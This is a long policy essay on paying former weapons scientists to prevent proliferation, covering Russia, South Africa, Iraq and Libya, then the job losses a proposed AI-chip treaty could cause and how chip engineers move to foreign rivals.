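Some critics thought the grants could help a Russian weapons program. Kramer, who made this charge in the most detail, wrote that most participants spent only a small part of their time on Western projects and the rest on weapons work, which they returned to full-time when the projects ended. He warned that the programs risked becoming a subsidy that helped keep Russia's weapons complexes running.

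In its guidance, IPP, the Energy Department's program, openly accepted that nuclear specialists could work on Russian nuclear weapons when they were not busy with its projects. That work did not break a treaty, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes Russia as a nuclear-weapon state. The same arrangement was more troubling at a biological institute, because developing weapons between projects would have violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

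Grants also helped keep institutes open. Directors of biological institutes told GAO that ISTC money was crucial to their budgets and helped them keep their core scientific staff. Alibek told the auditors he believed Biopreparat's leaders tolerated foreign funding because it kept the institutes intact and scientifically active when the leaders could not pay for them.

Some of the equipment could serve either civilian or weapons research. In 1999 the United States spent about $500,000 to upgrade a facility in Pushchino that bred laboratory rodents, which can be used to test both medicines and weapons. The facility was at an institute where the Soviet Defense Ministry had built a large animal-testing center ten years earlier.

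Another part of the charge is that foreign grants can free a government's own money for covert work. Suppose a ministry pays $1 million a year in salaries at an institute that foreigners can visit, and foreign grants start to cover $200,000 of it. The ministry can now move $200,000 to a closed institute. Auditors of the grants would find nothing wrong, because every foreign dollar paid for civilian research. GAO warned that American assistance might allow Russia to shift funds this way.

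This was probably a smaller problem than the preservation of skills, because the sums were small. From 1994 to 1999 the United States allocated about $20 million for research with former bioweapons scientists at more than 30 institutes. That averages at most $110,000 per institute a year, and American laboratories kept some of it. The Russian state had also already withdrawn much of its own money. The operating budget at Obolensk, one of the main bioweapons institutes, fell from about $25 million in 1991 to $2.5 million in 1999, which left much less to move elsewhere.

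The research itself could also improve weapons skills. GAO reported in 2001 that American reviewers had turned down a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. According to a summary of the auditors' 1999 findings by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, some IPP projects that went ahead might have accidentally given Russian scientists useful defense knowledge, but the auditors found no evidence that this had happened. The risk was greater in biology, where vaccine research and weapons research use much of the same equipment. In 2000 the United States was planning to spend $36 million on joint research into dangerous germs to improve its own defenses.

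### Limits from Congress, and the defenders' reply

Congress tightened the rules for IPP money available after fiscal year 1999. According to GAO, the Energy Department could no longer use it to supplement the income of anyone working on chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles to deliver such weapons. The department also could not fund an institute or scientist if the Energy Secretary determined that they had made contact about weapons of mass destruction with a country of concern.

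The ban on current weapons work did not mention nuclear weapons, so it changed little about the arrangement in IPP's guidance. It was also hard to enforce, because the department relied mostly on self-declarations. A rule about who receives a grant also can't prevent a ministry from using the money it saves to pay somebody else.

The departments of State, Defense and Energy agreed that the aid carried risks but argued that "the benefits far outweigh the remaining risks", as the Acronym Institute quotes them. Without the aid, they said, the institutes would be more vulnerable to recruiters from countries such as Iran. Anne Harrington, a State Department official who coordinated this work, added that Russia would study dangerous germs whatever the United States did. She thought it was better to involve the leading scientists and guide them toward peaceful work.

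Some evidence supports the first of these arguments. Officials at three institutes told GAO that countries of concern had approached them about questionable research, and that they had refused because of a pledge the United States required from every institute it funded. The institute officials had an obvious reason to tell American auditors this, but State and Defense officials also had classified evidence that the programs had discouraged cooperation with such countries at 15 or more institutes.

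But this evidence is about sales abroad. The pledge also ruled out offensive research, but it applied only to institutes that received American money. For the most sensitive projects, the Defense Department wanted to place American scientists in the Russian laboratories, at a cost of about $250,000 a year each. Officials acknowledged that even then, a Russian scientist could later take his skills and results to a military institute that foreigners could not enter. Defenders of the aid had a good case that it made sales less likely, but they had no way to prevent the Russian government from using the same people.

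### What visitors saw

Supporters also claimed that the programs made secret institutes more visible. Over several years, American officials could learn from proposals and repeated visits who worked at an institute, what equipment it had and whether people's accounts of their work made sense.

By 2000 the United States had some access to more than 30 of about 50 nonmilitary institutes from the Soviet program, including 15 of the 20 in Russia that the State Department considered most important. By 2002 cooperative projects had involved more than 40 institutes, according to the Congressional Research Service.

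At Vector, the Siberian virology institute, GAO's auditors saw one of the institute's two large chambers for testing how germs spread through the air. Defense Department officials said neither had been used in years. Vector also held one of the world's two authorized stocks of smallpox and more than 15,000 viral strains. The Defense Department told Congress in January 2000 that its access had given it "high confidence" that institutes such as Vector and Obolensk were not currently doing offensive work.

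That is a meaningful finding, although the department helped fund the programs and so had an interest in their success. In December 1999 the auditors toured buildings connected with American-funded projects at the invitation of institute officials. Repeated visits of this kind make it harder to hide a large program in the same laboratories, but they don't give visitors an inspector's right to enter any room.

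Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was a much clearer success. The plant there had been the world's largest anthrax production facility, able to make about 300 tons of spores in 220 days. The United States paid $4 million to remove the plant's production equipment. Defense officials attributed the smooth progress to a good relationship with Kazakhstan's government and a formal agreement that allowed the work. Russia had not signed a similar agreement, so the Defense Department could not begin dismantling facilities there.

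Russia also kept its military biological institutes closed to outsiders, including those at Kirov, Yekaterinburg, Sergiyev Posad and Strizhi. The United States, Britain and Russia had started mutual inspections in 1992, and foreign inspectors visited some nonmilitary Russian sites. Russia demanded access to private pharmaceutical companies in return, and halted the inspections in 1994. Tucker reported that American and Russian military officials agreed in principle in December 1998 to visit each other's military biodefense sites. In March 2000 the Americans still had no access, and State and Defense officials were still concerned that offensive research might be continuing there. The generals who had run the Soviet program now led Russia's much smaller biodefense program.

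A government that knows which laboratories foreigners visit can put its secret work somewhere else. The high confidence about Vector and Obolensk is therefore little reason for confidence about Sergiyev Posad, or about the 15 or more nonmilitary institutes that had never received ISTC money. The visits did narrow the search for secret work, and they gave scientists foreign contacts to whom they might report a violation. But the insiders who exposed Biopreparat defected before the ISTC had paid anyone.

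The host state can also make such contacts harder. Biopreparat no longer funded its old institutes, but it was still able to fire the director of one that had received substantial American money. In May 2001 the Russian Academy of Sciences told its researchers to report their foreign grants, visitors and publications, and Kramer expected stricter controls on weapons scientists.

### Four uses of a payment program

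Payments to specialists can do four different things, and they are not equally useful against a host state's own program.

A grant can make a foreign offer less tempting to specialists, but it does almost nothing to stop their own government from running a covert program.

Grants for civilian research can take up time that scientists would otherwise spend on weapons. In practice the grants left most people plenty of time for both, but a grant program could pay for much more of their time. Thomas Cochran, a nuclear weapons expert writing in Sokolski and Riisager, calculated that paying 32,000 Russian nuclear weapons workers at the ISTC's rate of about $4,700 a year would cost $150 million annually. That was more than three times what the ISTC spent in 1999, but small compared with a defense budget. Paying them would slow a covert program only if the government let them leave weapons work and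 did not replace them.

**Showing outsiders who is doing what** can help against a host state's own program, because visits and personal contacts can reveal a violation or make it harder to hide. How much it helps depends on which sites and people the government lets foreigners see.

**Compensating a state for accepting limits.** Money can also influence the government's decision, which grants to individual scientists mostly don't affect. In Kazakhstan, the United States paid to dismantle a plant that the government was willing to give up. In Russia, the State Department warned that offensive research or sales of expertise would immediately affect aid. But American research funding for the biological institutes averaged little more than $3 million a year, probably far too little to persuade a government that valued a secret weapons program to give it up. A larger payment might, but the government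 could take the money and cheat unless inspectors could enter the places where cheating was most likely.

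## What happened in South Africa, Iraq and Libya?

By 2004, South Africa, Iraq and Libya had each ended weapons programs whose key people were few enough to list by name. Nobody set up anything like the ISTC for them. South Africa gave its nuclear weapons staff ordinary severance pay and took legal action when 16 of them threatened to sell secrets, but it rehired the head of its chemical and biological program after he began traveling to Libya. The United States spent a few million dollars on projects for Iraqi and Libyan scientists, and almost none of the money for the Libyan projects reached Libya. Paying the right people is cheaper when there are few of them, but they can also see more easily how much their silence might be worth.

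### South Africa's bomb makers

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons before President F. W. de Klerk halted the program in September 1989. *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007), a University of Pretoria study led by André Buys, estimates that about 400 people worked directly on the weapons over the years. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) puts the total at about 1,000, probably because it includes people who enriched the uranium or helped in other ways.

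South Africa laid off its weapons staff gradually. They first dismantled the weapons they had built, and the state arms industry then tried to find civilian work for their factory, Advena. The first large group lost their jobs in 1991, and the factory closed in 1993. Severance followed the industry's standard rules, which gave one week's pay for each completed year of service until April 1992 and two weeks' pay after that. Average service was seven and a half years, so a typical package was worth 7 weeks' pay under the first rule and 14 under the second. Those who did not find work immediately were typically unemployed for six months.

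In 2004 Buys surveyed former staff and received 118 usable responses. Almost half of those who had been through a layoff thought their package was unfair. Buys classed 71 percent of this group as "very dissatisfied", but the index lowered scores for lost income or time unemployed, so people who had lost their jobs were likely to score badly whatever they felt. Only 8.5 percent of all respondents said they had left with a grudge.

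In March 1994, a month before South Africa's first democratic election, 16 former staff said they would reveal information to the highest bidder unless they got packages worth more than $1 million. Some Advena workers had already taken their employer to court. Many believed that government money for winding up the program was meant for their severance. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's cable *South Africa* (1994) cites local press reports that the 16 were missile and nuclear scientists who had threatened to expose the program's foreign suppliers and offered to build bombs for anyone who would guarantee their salaries.

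The Wisconsin Project's *South Africa Gives Up Nukes and Missiles; Now Gets High-Tech Imports* reports that in 1994, under American pressure, South Africa also agreed not to build long-range missiles and to destroy the plants for its large rockets. Giving up its nuclear and missile programs made it easier for the country to import advanced technology, but did not help the engineers who had lost their jobs.

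Armscor, the state arms agency, got a court order against the 16 and threatened to prosecute them under secrecy laws, and the 16 dropped their own threat. Some of them later said in private interviews that they had been bluffing to improve their bargaining position. They would probably have said so even if they had been serious, since the alternative was to admit planning a crime. Still, someone who really meant to sell secrets would have had little reason to warn the government first. It is less clear whether the threat gained them anything. One survey respondent complained that Armscor had later settled with other weapons staff.

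Buys knew of no former weapons staff who had helped another country get nuclear weapons. Four respondents to his survey had received foreign job offers in nuclear or arms work, and about 16 percent of the former staff he could trace had worked abroad. But the survey was voluntary, and only one person on his contact list had an overseas address, so it could easily have missed the people most likely to have helped another country.

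Generous pay does not explain the lack of known sales. Since August 1993 it had been a crime for South Africans to help develop weapons of mass destruction. About half of the respondents thought ending the program had been right, and only a quarter said they had skills specific to nuclear weapons. The secrecy rules were less helpful, because staff disagreed about what they were. About 55 percent thought they could disclose nothing, while 20 percent thought only technical details were still secret. One respondent reported talking freely but finding that nobody was very interested.

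### The man who went to Libya

Wouter Basson, a military doctor, ran Project Coast, South Africa's covert chemical and biological weapons program. De Klerk made him retire in March 1993, and Transnet, the state transport company, hired him immediately. *The Rollback of South Africa's Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (Burgess and Purkitt, 2001) reports that he first went to Libya for Transnet that October and made five visits in two years. Western intelligence agencies already believed that Libya had built a large chemical weapons plant at Rabta.

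Accounts of what Basson did in Libya differ. *A Libyan connection?* (Burger, 2001) reports that prosecutors found evidence only of commercial trips, and that he was exploring plans for a heart hospital, a cigarette factory and a railway. General Georg Meiring, who led the armed forces after 1994, believed that Basson had not passed on the program's secrets but suggested that he had taught the Libyans some defensive techniques. Burgess and Purkitt thought Basson might have sold secrets.

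The United States and Britain protested formally in April 1994 and demanded that South Africa destroy the program's technical records. South Africa refused, calling them a "national asset". When the trips continued, the two governments urged South Africa to rehire Basson. The Mail & Guardian's *Basson* (2012) reports that he later testified that the two governments had first wanted to employ him themselves, but President Nelson Mandela's government disliked the idea and took him back. The surgeon general at the time said instead that Basson had turned down a foreign offer of a job and money.

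The Office of the President's *Re-employment of Dr Wouter Basson* (1997) cited South Africa's duties under weapons treaties to justify rehiring him. According to Sapa's news agency report *Basson re-employed to exercise control* (1997), Ronnie Kasrils, the deputy defense minister, told a parliamentary committee that a job was the best way to control Basson's movements. A defense expert from the ruling party added that no law at the time could have stopped Basson. The 1993 law covered weapons work, but a trip to discuss a railway was presumably legal.

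Basson became a civilian heart specialist at a military hospital and stayed in the job until 2003. How well this worked is unclear. Burgess and Purkitt date the rehiring to May 1995 and say that he went to Libya again that October. Kasrils said that officials approved the job only in September and that Basson started in October, so he may have made the last trip before he started work. The trips apparently stopped after that, as the government wanted.

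Giving Basson a job did not secure his documents. In January 1997 police arrested him in a drug sting, and investigators then found trunks of Project Coast papers that he was supposed to have destroyed. A former director of one of the program's laboratories alleged that Basson had kept them because they were valuable, and possibly to blackmail people for protection. Basson went on trial in 1999, and the court acquitted him of 46 charges ranging from murder to fraud, according to Dawn's *S Africa's Dr Death wants his job back*. By August 2000 the state had paid about $500,000 toward his legal costs.

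Basson was working for a state company when he went to Libya, and he went on its business, so poverty doesn't explain this case. A small grant of the kind that helped Russian physicists would probably have made no difference to him.

### Iraq after 2003

The 2003 American invasion removed the government that had employed Iraq's weapons scientists. The 2004 review *Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise* cites reports that neighboring Iran, and possibly other countries, had approached Iraqi weapons and missile scientists. It is unclear whether any accepted. At the time, a State Department-led team attached to the occupation authority in Baghdad was designing a program to give the scientists civilian work.

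The Energy Department joined in at the State Department's request, using IPP, its program for former Soviet scientists. GAO found that by May 2007 the department had spent about $2.7 million in Iraq and approved 29 projects, including research on radon exposure, radioactive substances in Baghdad's watershed and salt-tolerant wheat.

The number of scientists these projects reached is also unclear, but the budget limited it. Over three years, $2.7 million could have paid 300 people $3,000 a year, with nothing left for equipment or for the American laboratories that ran the projects. The State Department's own spending would be in addition to the $2.7 million.

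Because of the violence, officials planned only short projects. Staff at Sandia, the American weapons laboratory that managed most of them, acknowledged that most had no commercial potential. A scientist in Baghdad could earn some money for a while but had little prospect of a lasting job. Engagement in Russia had at least given people time to wait for the economy to recover, but in Iraq in 2007 it was much less clear what improvement they could expect.

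### Libya after 2003

Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons in December 2003. Its government stayed in power and told the Americans that it would keep paying its former weapons scientists. The US Energy Department estimated that about 200 of them had dangerous knowledge, but it concentrated on converting their workplaces instead of paying them. At Tajura, once the home of Libya's nuclear research center, American experts helped the staff move into desalination and water chemistry.

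By May 2007 the department had spent $934,000 on five projects. Its own laboratories received $910,000, and $24,000 was spent in Libya, or $120 for each of the 200 scientists. Libya was already paying their salaries, which makes the imbalance less damning. The department said that in its Libya work it would keep exceeding Congress's 35 percent cap on the laboratories' share of the money while it tried to get the law clarified.

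The arrangement also depended on the Libyan government surviving. American officials planned to finish by 2009, and rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Sharon Weiner later wrote in an article for the Arms Control Association that Libya was among the "war-torn states" whose weapons experts worried Washington, and that IPP's successor had programs there. It is unclear what those programs did for the 200 scientists after Gaddafi fell.

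Leaving Libya to pay the scientists made them less likely to sell their skills abroad, at least while the government lasted. It did nothing to prevent Gaddafi from restarting a program in secret, because the people he would have needed were still on his payroll.

### Does a short list help?

The programs in Russia paid tens of thousands of people and often could not tell who had worked on weapons. Identifying weapons workers was much easier in South Africa, where Buys could still put together a list of 295 names more than ten years after the program ended.

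Better severance would also have been affordable. If the $1 million was the total for all 16, each of them wanted about $62,500. The survey suggests that about 150 of the 400 weapons staff lost their jobs in layoffs, so paying each of them that much would have cost about $9.5 million. The military paid about $11 million to the new owners of a single Project Coast company when it canceled their research contract.

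But people on a short list have more bargaining power. A Russian physicist who demanded more than the ISTC's usual rate could have lost his place to another applicant. A specialist who knows he is one of very few can ask for a price based on the damage he could do rather than the value of his work. He can also come back for more after being paid, because he keeps the knowledge.

The South African cases suggest that this power has limits. To carry out their threat, the 16 would have needed a buyer and risked prison, and the government already knew who they were. Basson made no such public threat, but two foreign governments lobbied on his behalf and he got a secure job. Rehiring him may still have been the right decision, given how much he knew, but it set an awkward precedent, because a laid-off bomb maker could have concluded that business trips to Libya were a better way to get a job than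 threats.

Buys recommended offering special severance to everyone when a program closes, with clear secrecy rules and a signed agreement restricting future work. The University of Pretoria study says the money should compensate for lost income rather than buy silence, because buying silence would mean paying people not to break the law. Compensating for lost income is also more practical, because lost income can be calculated and has a ceiling, while the value of a secret depends on what the most desperate buyer will pay.

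None of this shows that paying people on a short list prevents sales. As far as anyone knows, South Africa's nuclear weapons staff sold nothing, even though their severance was poor. Buys linked only one South African to illegal nuclear trade, Johan Meyer, who became involved with the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Meyer had left the state uranium enrichment company in 1980 and then supplied its plants with piping as a contractor. He had never worked at the weapons factory, so a list based on its payroll would have missed him.

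## Would a treaty limiting AI chips put engineers out of work?

A treaty limiting AI chips would probably cost some chip engineers their jobs, but the number would depend on how far it restricted production. If fabs could keep making AI chips under inspection, most production staff would stay employed, though people who develop better chips might lose their jobs. A complete halt to AI chip production could displace thousands of people at TSMC alone.

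### Production under inspection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than it took to train some near-leading models in mid-2025. Companies could still run existing models.

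Under Article VI of the draft, inspectors would track every new AI chip from the plant where it was made to a declared data center. A plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could. The article sets no deadline for the inspectors to be ready, so even this fairly mild design could begin with a temporary halt in AI chip production. The plant could still make phone processors in the meantime, and members could trade these freely with each other.

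Orders for AI chips might fall anyway. Developers would need no chips for forbidden training runs, and the coalition would normally refuse sales to countries outside the treaty. But running existing models also takes a great many chips. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reported in March that rental prices were rising even for AI chips almost two generations old. If most of the demand behind those prices came from running models, the fabs could stay busy.

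Article VI also lets the coalition's governing council cap yearly production. The cap is meant to allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth, without letting a country stockpile chips and then leave the treaty. Even a cap at replacement level could cut production sharply. If output had doubled every year and chips last four years, the world's stock would be 1.875 times the latest year's output. Replacing a quarter of that stock each year would take about 47 percent of current production.

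### Research and design staff

Article VIII restricts research on more powerful or more efficient AI chips and on better ways of making them. The coalition's technical body would class each kind of research as "Controlled", which could continue under monitoring, or "Banned", which no member could carry out, fund or teach. Scher and colleagues worry that efficient chips would make a secret data center easier to hide, because it would use less electricity, and that new manufacturing methods could let someone make chips outside the monitored supply chain.

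Research and design staff could therefore lose their work while factories were still running at full capacity. If the technical body banned new designs, an Nvidia engineer hired to make next year's AI processor faster would have to do something else, while a technician making this year's processor could keep working.

Restricting research on AI chips without affecting other chips would be hard. TSMC, which spent about NT$246 billion on research and development in 2025, is developing a process called A14 for phones as well as AI. Some of its research takes place inside the fabs, where engineers improve processes already in use, so the technical body would have to decide whether raising the share of chips that work counts as an advance in fabrication.

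Scher and colleagues would restrict only research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the treaty harder to verify. A related version of the treaty text, *Article VIII*, restricts any advance in making "AI-relevant" chips, which could easily include A14. How many researchers lost their jobs would depend heavily on how officials interpreted such phrases.

Equipment makers could also lose orders, even if existing fabs kept running. The United States and China, the council's first members, would both have to agree to any transfer of equipment for making AI chips. ASML's most advanced machines print chips for both phones and AI, so the company could lose orders for both uses if there were a dispute in the council.

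### A complete halt

Scher and colleagues also discuss banning the production of new AI chips if inspectors could not monitor production or prevent smuggling. They prefer monitored production because AI chips have valuable permitted uses. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps monitored production and requires plants to accept monitoring or shut down.

A halt would make it harder for a government to break the treaty quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled both their AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. But a halt would put the most engineers out of work, and some might sell their skills abroad. Monitored production would give engineers less reason to sell their skills, but it would leave their own government with experienced staff it could move to a secret fab.

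### How many people work on AI chips?

Scher and colleagues counted about 896,000 employees at ten major hardware companies. They wanted to know how many people a research ban might have to cover, so the figure is a poor guide to job losses. Samsung and Huawei account for more than half of the total (471,000) because the count includes all their employees, even those who make televisions or phone networks. Scher and colleagues think only a few thousand researchers may be crucial.

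Some of the figures are also out of date. The draft gives Intel 125,000 employees and AMD 26,000 for 2023. The hardware site 3DTested reports 85,100 at Intel and about 31,000 at AMD for the end of 2025. TSMC had 90,557, compared with 84,000 in the draft. Updating these figures reduces the total to about 868,000, or roughly 397,000 without Samsung and Huawei.

A better estimate multiplies one company's staff by the share who work on AI chips, and then by the share of those who could not move to other chips. If the company has 80,000 staff, 25 percent work on AI chips and 40 percent of those could not move, a halt would displace 8,000 people. With TSMC's current headcount, the estimate rises to about 9,100. Both percentages are guesses, since TSMC breaks down its staff by type of job but not by product.

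The table applies the same guesses to each treaty design. It assumes AI chip work would fall by a tenth under monitored production and by half under a cap.

| Treaty design | AI chip work lost | TSMC staff displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored production | 10% | about 900 |
| Yearly cap near replacement level | 50% | about 4,500 |
| Complete halt | 100% | about 9,100 |

These figures leave out researchers displaced by Article VIII. They suggest that a chip designer could lose more employees than a much larger manufacturer. Nvidia has about 36,000 employees. If 80 percent of them worked on AI products and 40 percent of those could not move to other work, a halt would displace about 11,500.

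### Why revenue is a poor guide to jobs

AI's share of chip sales may not be a good replacement for the 25 percent guess. Gartner (2026), a market research company, forecast in August that AI data centers would account for 36.5 percent of the chip industry's revenue in 2026. SemiAnalysis puts high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips and ordinary server processors, at 58 percent of TSMC's revenue.

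But higher prices can raise revenue without creating more work for technicians. Gartner expects memory revenue to almost quadruple, from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026, largely because of higher prices.

Counting chips would instead understate AI's share of the work, because a large AI processor takes far more work to make than the simple chip in a phone charger. The consultancy Deloitte expected AI chips to bring in about half of the industry's 2026 revenue from fewer than 20 million chips. That is about 0.002 percent of the roughly 1.05 trillion chips of all kinds that the industry sold in 2025 (Deloitte's own figure of 0.2 percent appears to be a slip).

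Wafers are probably the best available measure, because fab staff run the machines that process them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2025. That share is rising fast. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Their figures cover a single family of processes and include the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into AI data centers, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

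TSMC also runs many older processes, so the share of its whole workforce that works on AI chips is probably well below 60 percent. A halt would displace about 4,300 people at TSMC if the share were 12 percent and about 21,700 if it were 60 percent. The guess of 25 percent is reasonable for 2026 but could soon be too low.

### Could phones, cars and memory fill the gap?

Phone and computer makers would welcome some of the freed capacity. In 2026 they were competing with AI companies for TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers, and Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of total demand for another two years. But customers outside AI were buying only about 40 percent of those wafers. To replace all the AI orders, they would have to buy two and a half times as many, or about seven times as many under the 2027 forecast. The second figure somewhat overstates the increase needed, because some phone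 makers will have moved to a newer process by then. Even so, a treaty would put more jobs at risk the longer the AI boom lasts before it.

Phone sales were also weakening. Chiam and colleagues saw signs of a fall of more than 10 percent in 2026, because expensive memory was pushing up the price of phones. A treaty could partly reverse the decline, since AI companies would buy less memory and its price would probably fall.

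Memory makers could switch products more easily. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory chips placed beside the processor. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that it makes up about 9 percent of all working memory capacity. It needs roughly three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same capacity, so it takes up a little over a fifth of the wafers used for working memory. Companies could use those wafers for ordinary memory, which was about as profitable in March 2026.

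But they could not all do this without lowering prices. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) reports that chip companies have often hired in booms and laid people off in slumps. A sudden loss of AI orders could therefore lead to layoffs among people who had never worked on an AI chip, and the estimates for TSMC do not include such losses.

TSMC might avoid some layoffs by not replacing people who leave. It hired more than 9,200 people in 2025, but its workforce grew by only 6,732, so roughly 2,500 people must have left. At that rate, TSMC would need more than three and a half years to shed the 9,100 jobs lost under a halt in the main estimate through departures alone, but less than two years to shed the 4,500 lost under a cap.

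### Do the forecast shortages settle the matter?

The chip industry expects a shortage of workers, which might suggest that displaced engineers would soon find new jobs. An industry official quoted by Yu (2026), in *Community colleges rush to expand semiconductor training as labor shortage looms*, says the United States could be short of as many as 157,000 chip workers by 2030. The Washington Examiner's *157,000 workers short* reports that chip companies will have to add about 189,000 people from 2026 to 2030, including more than 104,000 engineers and about 73,000 technicians, and that 127,000 to 157,000 of the jobs could go unfilled.

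Kahl (2026), in *Experience Required*, traces the forecast to the consultancy McKinsey and two industry training groups, and notes that it is a scenario based on plants companies have announced. Demand for AI is one reason companies are building so much. If a treaty led them to cancel plants, it would remove some of the vacancies that displaced engineers were supposed to fill.

The American shortage could persist despite many cancellations, though. If the gap is simply the jobs needed minus the workers available, the forecast implies only 32,000 to 62,000 new workers. A treaty would then have to eliminate between two-thirds and five-sixths of the planned new jobs to end the shortage.

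Other evidence of a shortage depends less on the AI boom. Karsten and Koslosky cite an estimate that American chipmakers were already short of about 13,000 workers in 2022, including 7,000 engineers. In Europe, nearly 30 percent of chip workers will retire by 2030, according to SEMI's *European Chips Skills Academy Publishes 2025 Skills Strategy Report* (2025), and employers will have to replace them whatever happens to AI.

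The worldwide forecast is less convincing. SemiMedia's *Semiconductor industry faces global shortage of 1 million skilled workers by 2030* (2025) attributes the forecast to SEMI, an industry association, but lists minimum shortages for the United States, Europe and Asia-Pacific that total only about 367,000.

Even a real shortage in 2030 may not help someone who needs a job now. More than 900 people completed a ten-day course for chip technicians in Arizona, but many of those who answered a survey were still looking for work because employers had slowed their hiring. The jobs may also be in the wrong country. A vacancy in Arizona is little help to a technician in Taiwan, because fabs hire technicians locally and American visa rules make it hard to recruit even engineers from abroad.

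### Who could change jobs?

Engineers and technicians on processor production lines would probably adjust most easily, provided that other customers bought enough wafers. The same processes make chips for phones, cars and AI, so many could stay at the same machines. Those who had to change employers would have an advantage over engineers from other industries, who typically need one to two years of extra training. Memory workers could also adjust fairly easily, although those who specialize in stacking chips might have to retrain.

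Packaging staff would have more trouble staying employed. AI processors depend on CoWoS, a TSMC method for joining a processor to its high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025. A halt would therefore idle most CoWoS lines, though the skills have some use elsewhere because TSMC uses other advanced packaging methods for phones.

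Chip designers have more portable skills. Someone who has designed an AI processor could work on chips for phones, cars or ordinary servers, and would not need to live near a fab. But if several AI chip companies cut their design teams at once, thousands of people would apply for the same jobs, and many might have to accept much lower pay.

Researchers who develop new manufacturing processes would be in the hardest position if the technical body banned their work, because no company in a member state could lawfully employ them to continue it. Given the shortage of production engineers, most could presumably find work on existing production lines, but a country outside the treaty could offer them the research they were trained to do.

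## Where do chip engineers go when they lose or leave their jobs?

Some chip engineers who lost their jobs or retired have gone to work for foreign rivals, but many of the recruits in recent court cases left good jobs for much higher pay. An employment program might have kept some of the retired and laid-off engineers working in their home countries, but it would have had little to offer a Samsung researcher who already had a good job.

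### What an engineer brings to a new fab

In September 2016 a Samsung researcher was about to join ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a new Chinese company. He copied the key points of a manufacturing recipe by hand into a 12-page notebook, according to *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026). The recipe gave the equipment and conditions for each of about 600 steps in making DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones.

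A recipe like this can save years of experiments, but a fab also has to carry out every step almost perfectly. If a single failed step ruins a chip, and each of the 600 steps works 99.9 percent of the time, about 55 percent of the chips will work, compared with only 5 percent if each step works 99.5 percent of the time. Real failures are less independent than this, but small differences in reliability still affect output enough to make experienced engineers' tacit knowledge very valuable.

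CXMT's leaders said they had obtained 2.8 terabytes of technical documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. They also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had led memory development there. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) argue in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that the documents did not explain which of Qimonda's design choices to keep or how to get a memory cell that worked only in the laboratory into mass production, and that Kuesters could tell CXMT's engineers both.

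Even then, the expert's knowledge may not spread far inside the company that hires them. According to *A study on the Role of Japanese Engineers in Korean Industrial Innovation*, what Korean engineers learned while training in Japan rarely spread through their companies. Staff changed jobs often, and some companies had no manuals for recording what they knew.

One recruit gives a chipmaker less than a bomb designer might give a weapons program. A government making AI chips in secret could tolerate high costs and a lot of waste, but it would still need machines that few companies sell and specialists for hundreds of steps. CXMT had 7,491 research staff in 2026, according to *We'll Pay Five Times Your Annual Salary* (Cho, 2026). Industry sources cited in Digitimes' *CXMT's South Korean hiring spree* say the company has more than 200 Korean engineers, which would equal about 3 percent of its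 research staff.

CXMT also needed an owner willing to wait years for a profit. State investors from the city of Hefei paid 14.4 billion of the first 18 billion yuan, and the company made its first annual profit only in 2025, nine years after it started.

### Engineers whose employers had let them go

Japan's electronics companies began cutting staff as they lost ground to Korean rivals. According to a Japanese newspaper article reposted by Industry Analysts, engineers who left after restructurings and forced retirements were then in demand in South Korea and China. It says they took trade secrets with them and their former employers could do little about it.

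Researchers at a Japanese government institute used patents to trace people who left Japanese electrical companies for foreign ones from 1976 to 2015. They found that 490 went to South Korean companies, 196 to Chinese ones and 350 to companies elsewhere, including Taiwan and Thailand (Tech Wire Asia, 2017). That is only about 26 people a year, but the count is limited to people senior enough to file patents, so it misses most production staff. It would also miss an engineer who kept his job in Japan and advised a Korean company in his spare time.

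Some of these engineers still had jobs when they left. Asia Economy's *Repeated Semiconductor Technology Leaks... Growing Concerns Over Following Japan's Footsteps* summarizes an interview in which one engineer explained why he joined Samsung in the 1980s, when Japan's chip industry was still very strong. He said Samsung took him to executive meetings although he was only a researcher, and he found this more worthwhile than spending the rest of his career on ordinary research. A program for unemployed engineers would not have covered him, but a better career at home might have kept him there.

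It is hard to say how much the Korean companies gained. By the 1990s Samsung was ahead of its Japanese rivals in the newest memory chips, but it had also invested heavily and trained its own engineers. *Growing Flow of Technology Drain*, a column from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, looked at engineers who had moved to Samsung SDI, the group's battery company. After the move, those of average skill filed about one more patent application a year, probably because their new employer set quotas. But they often worked with other Japanese engineers, so the column suggests that less of their knowledge reached Korean colleagues.

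Qimonda is a clearer case of job losses helping a foreign rival. It went bankrupt in January 2009, after memory prices collapsed. Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese company, bought its whole research center in Xi'an, China, which had 400 to 500 engineers. Wang and colleagues write that CXMT benefited as individual engineers later spread through the industry.

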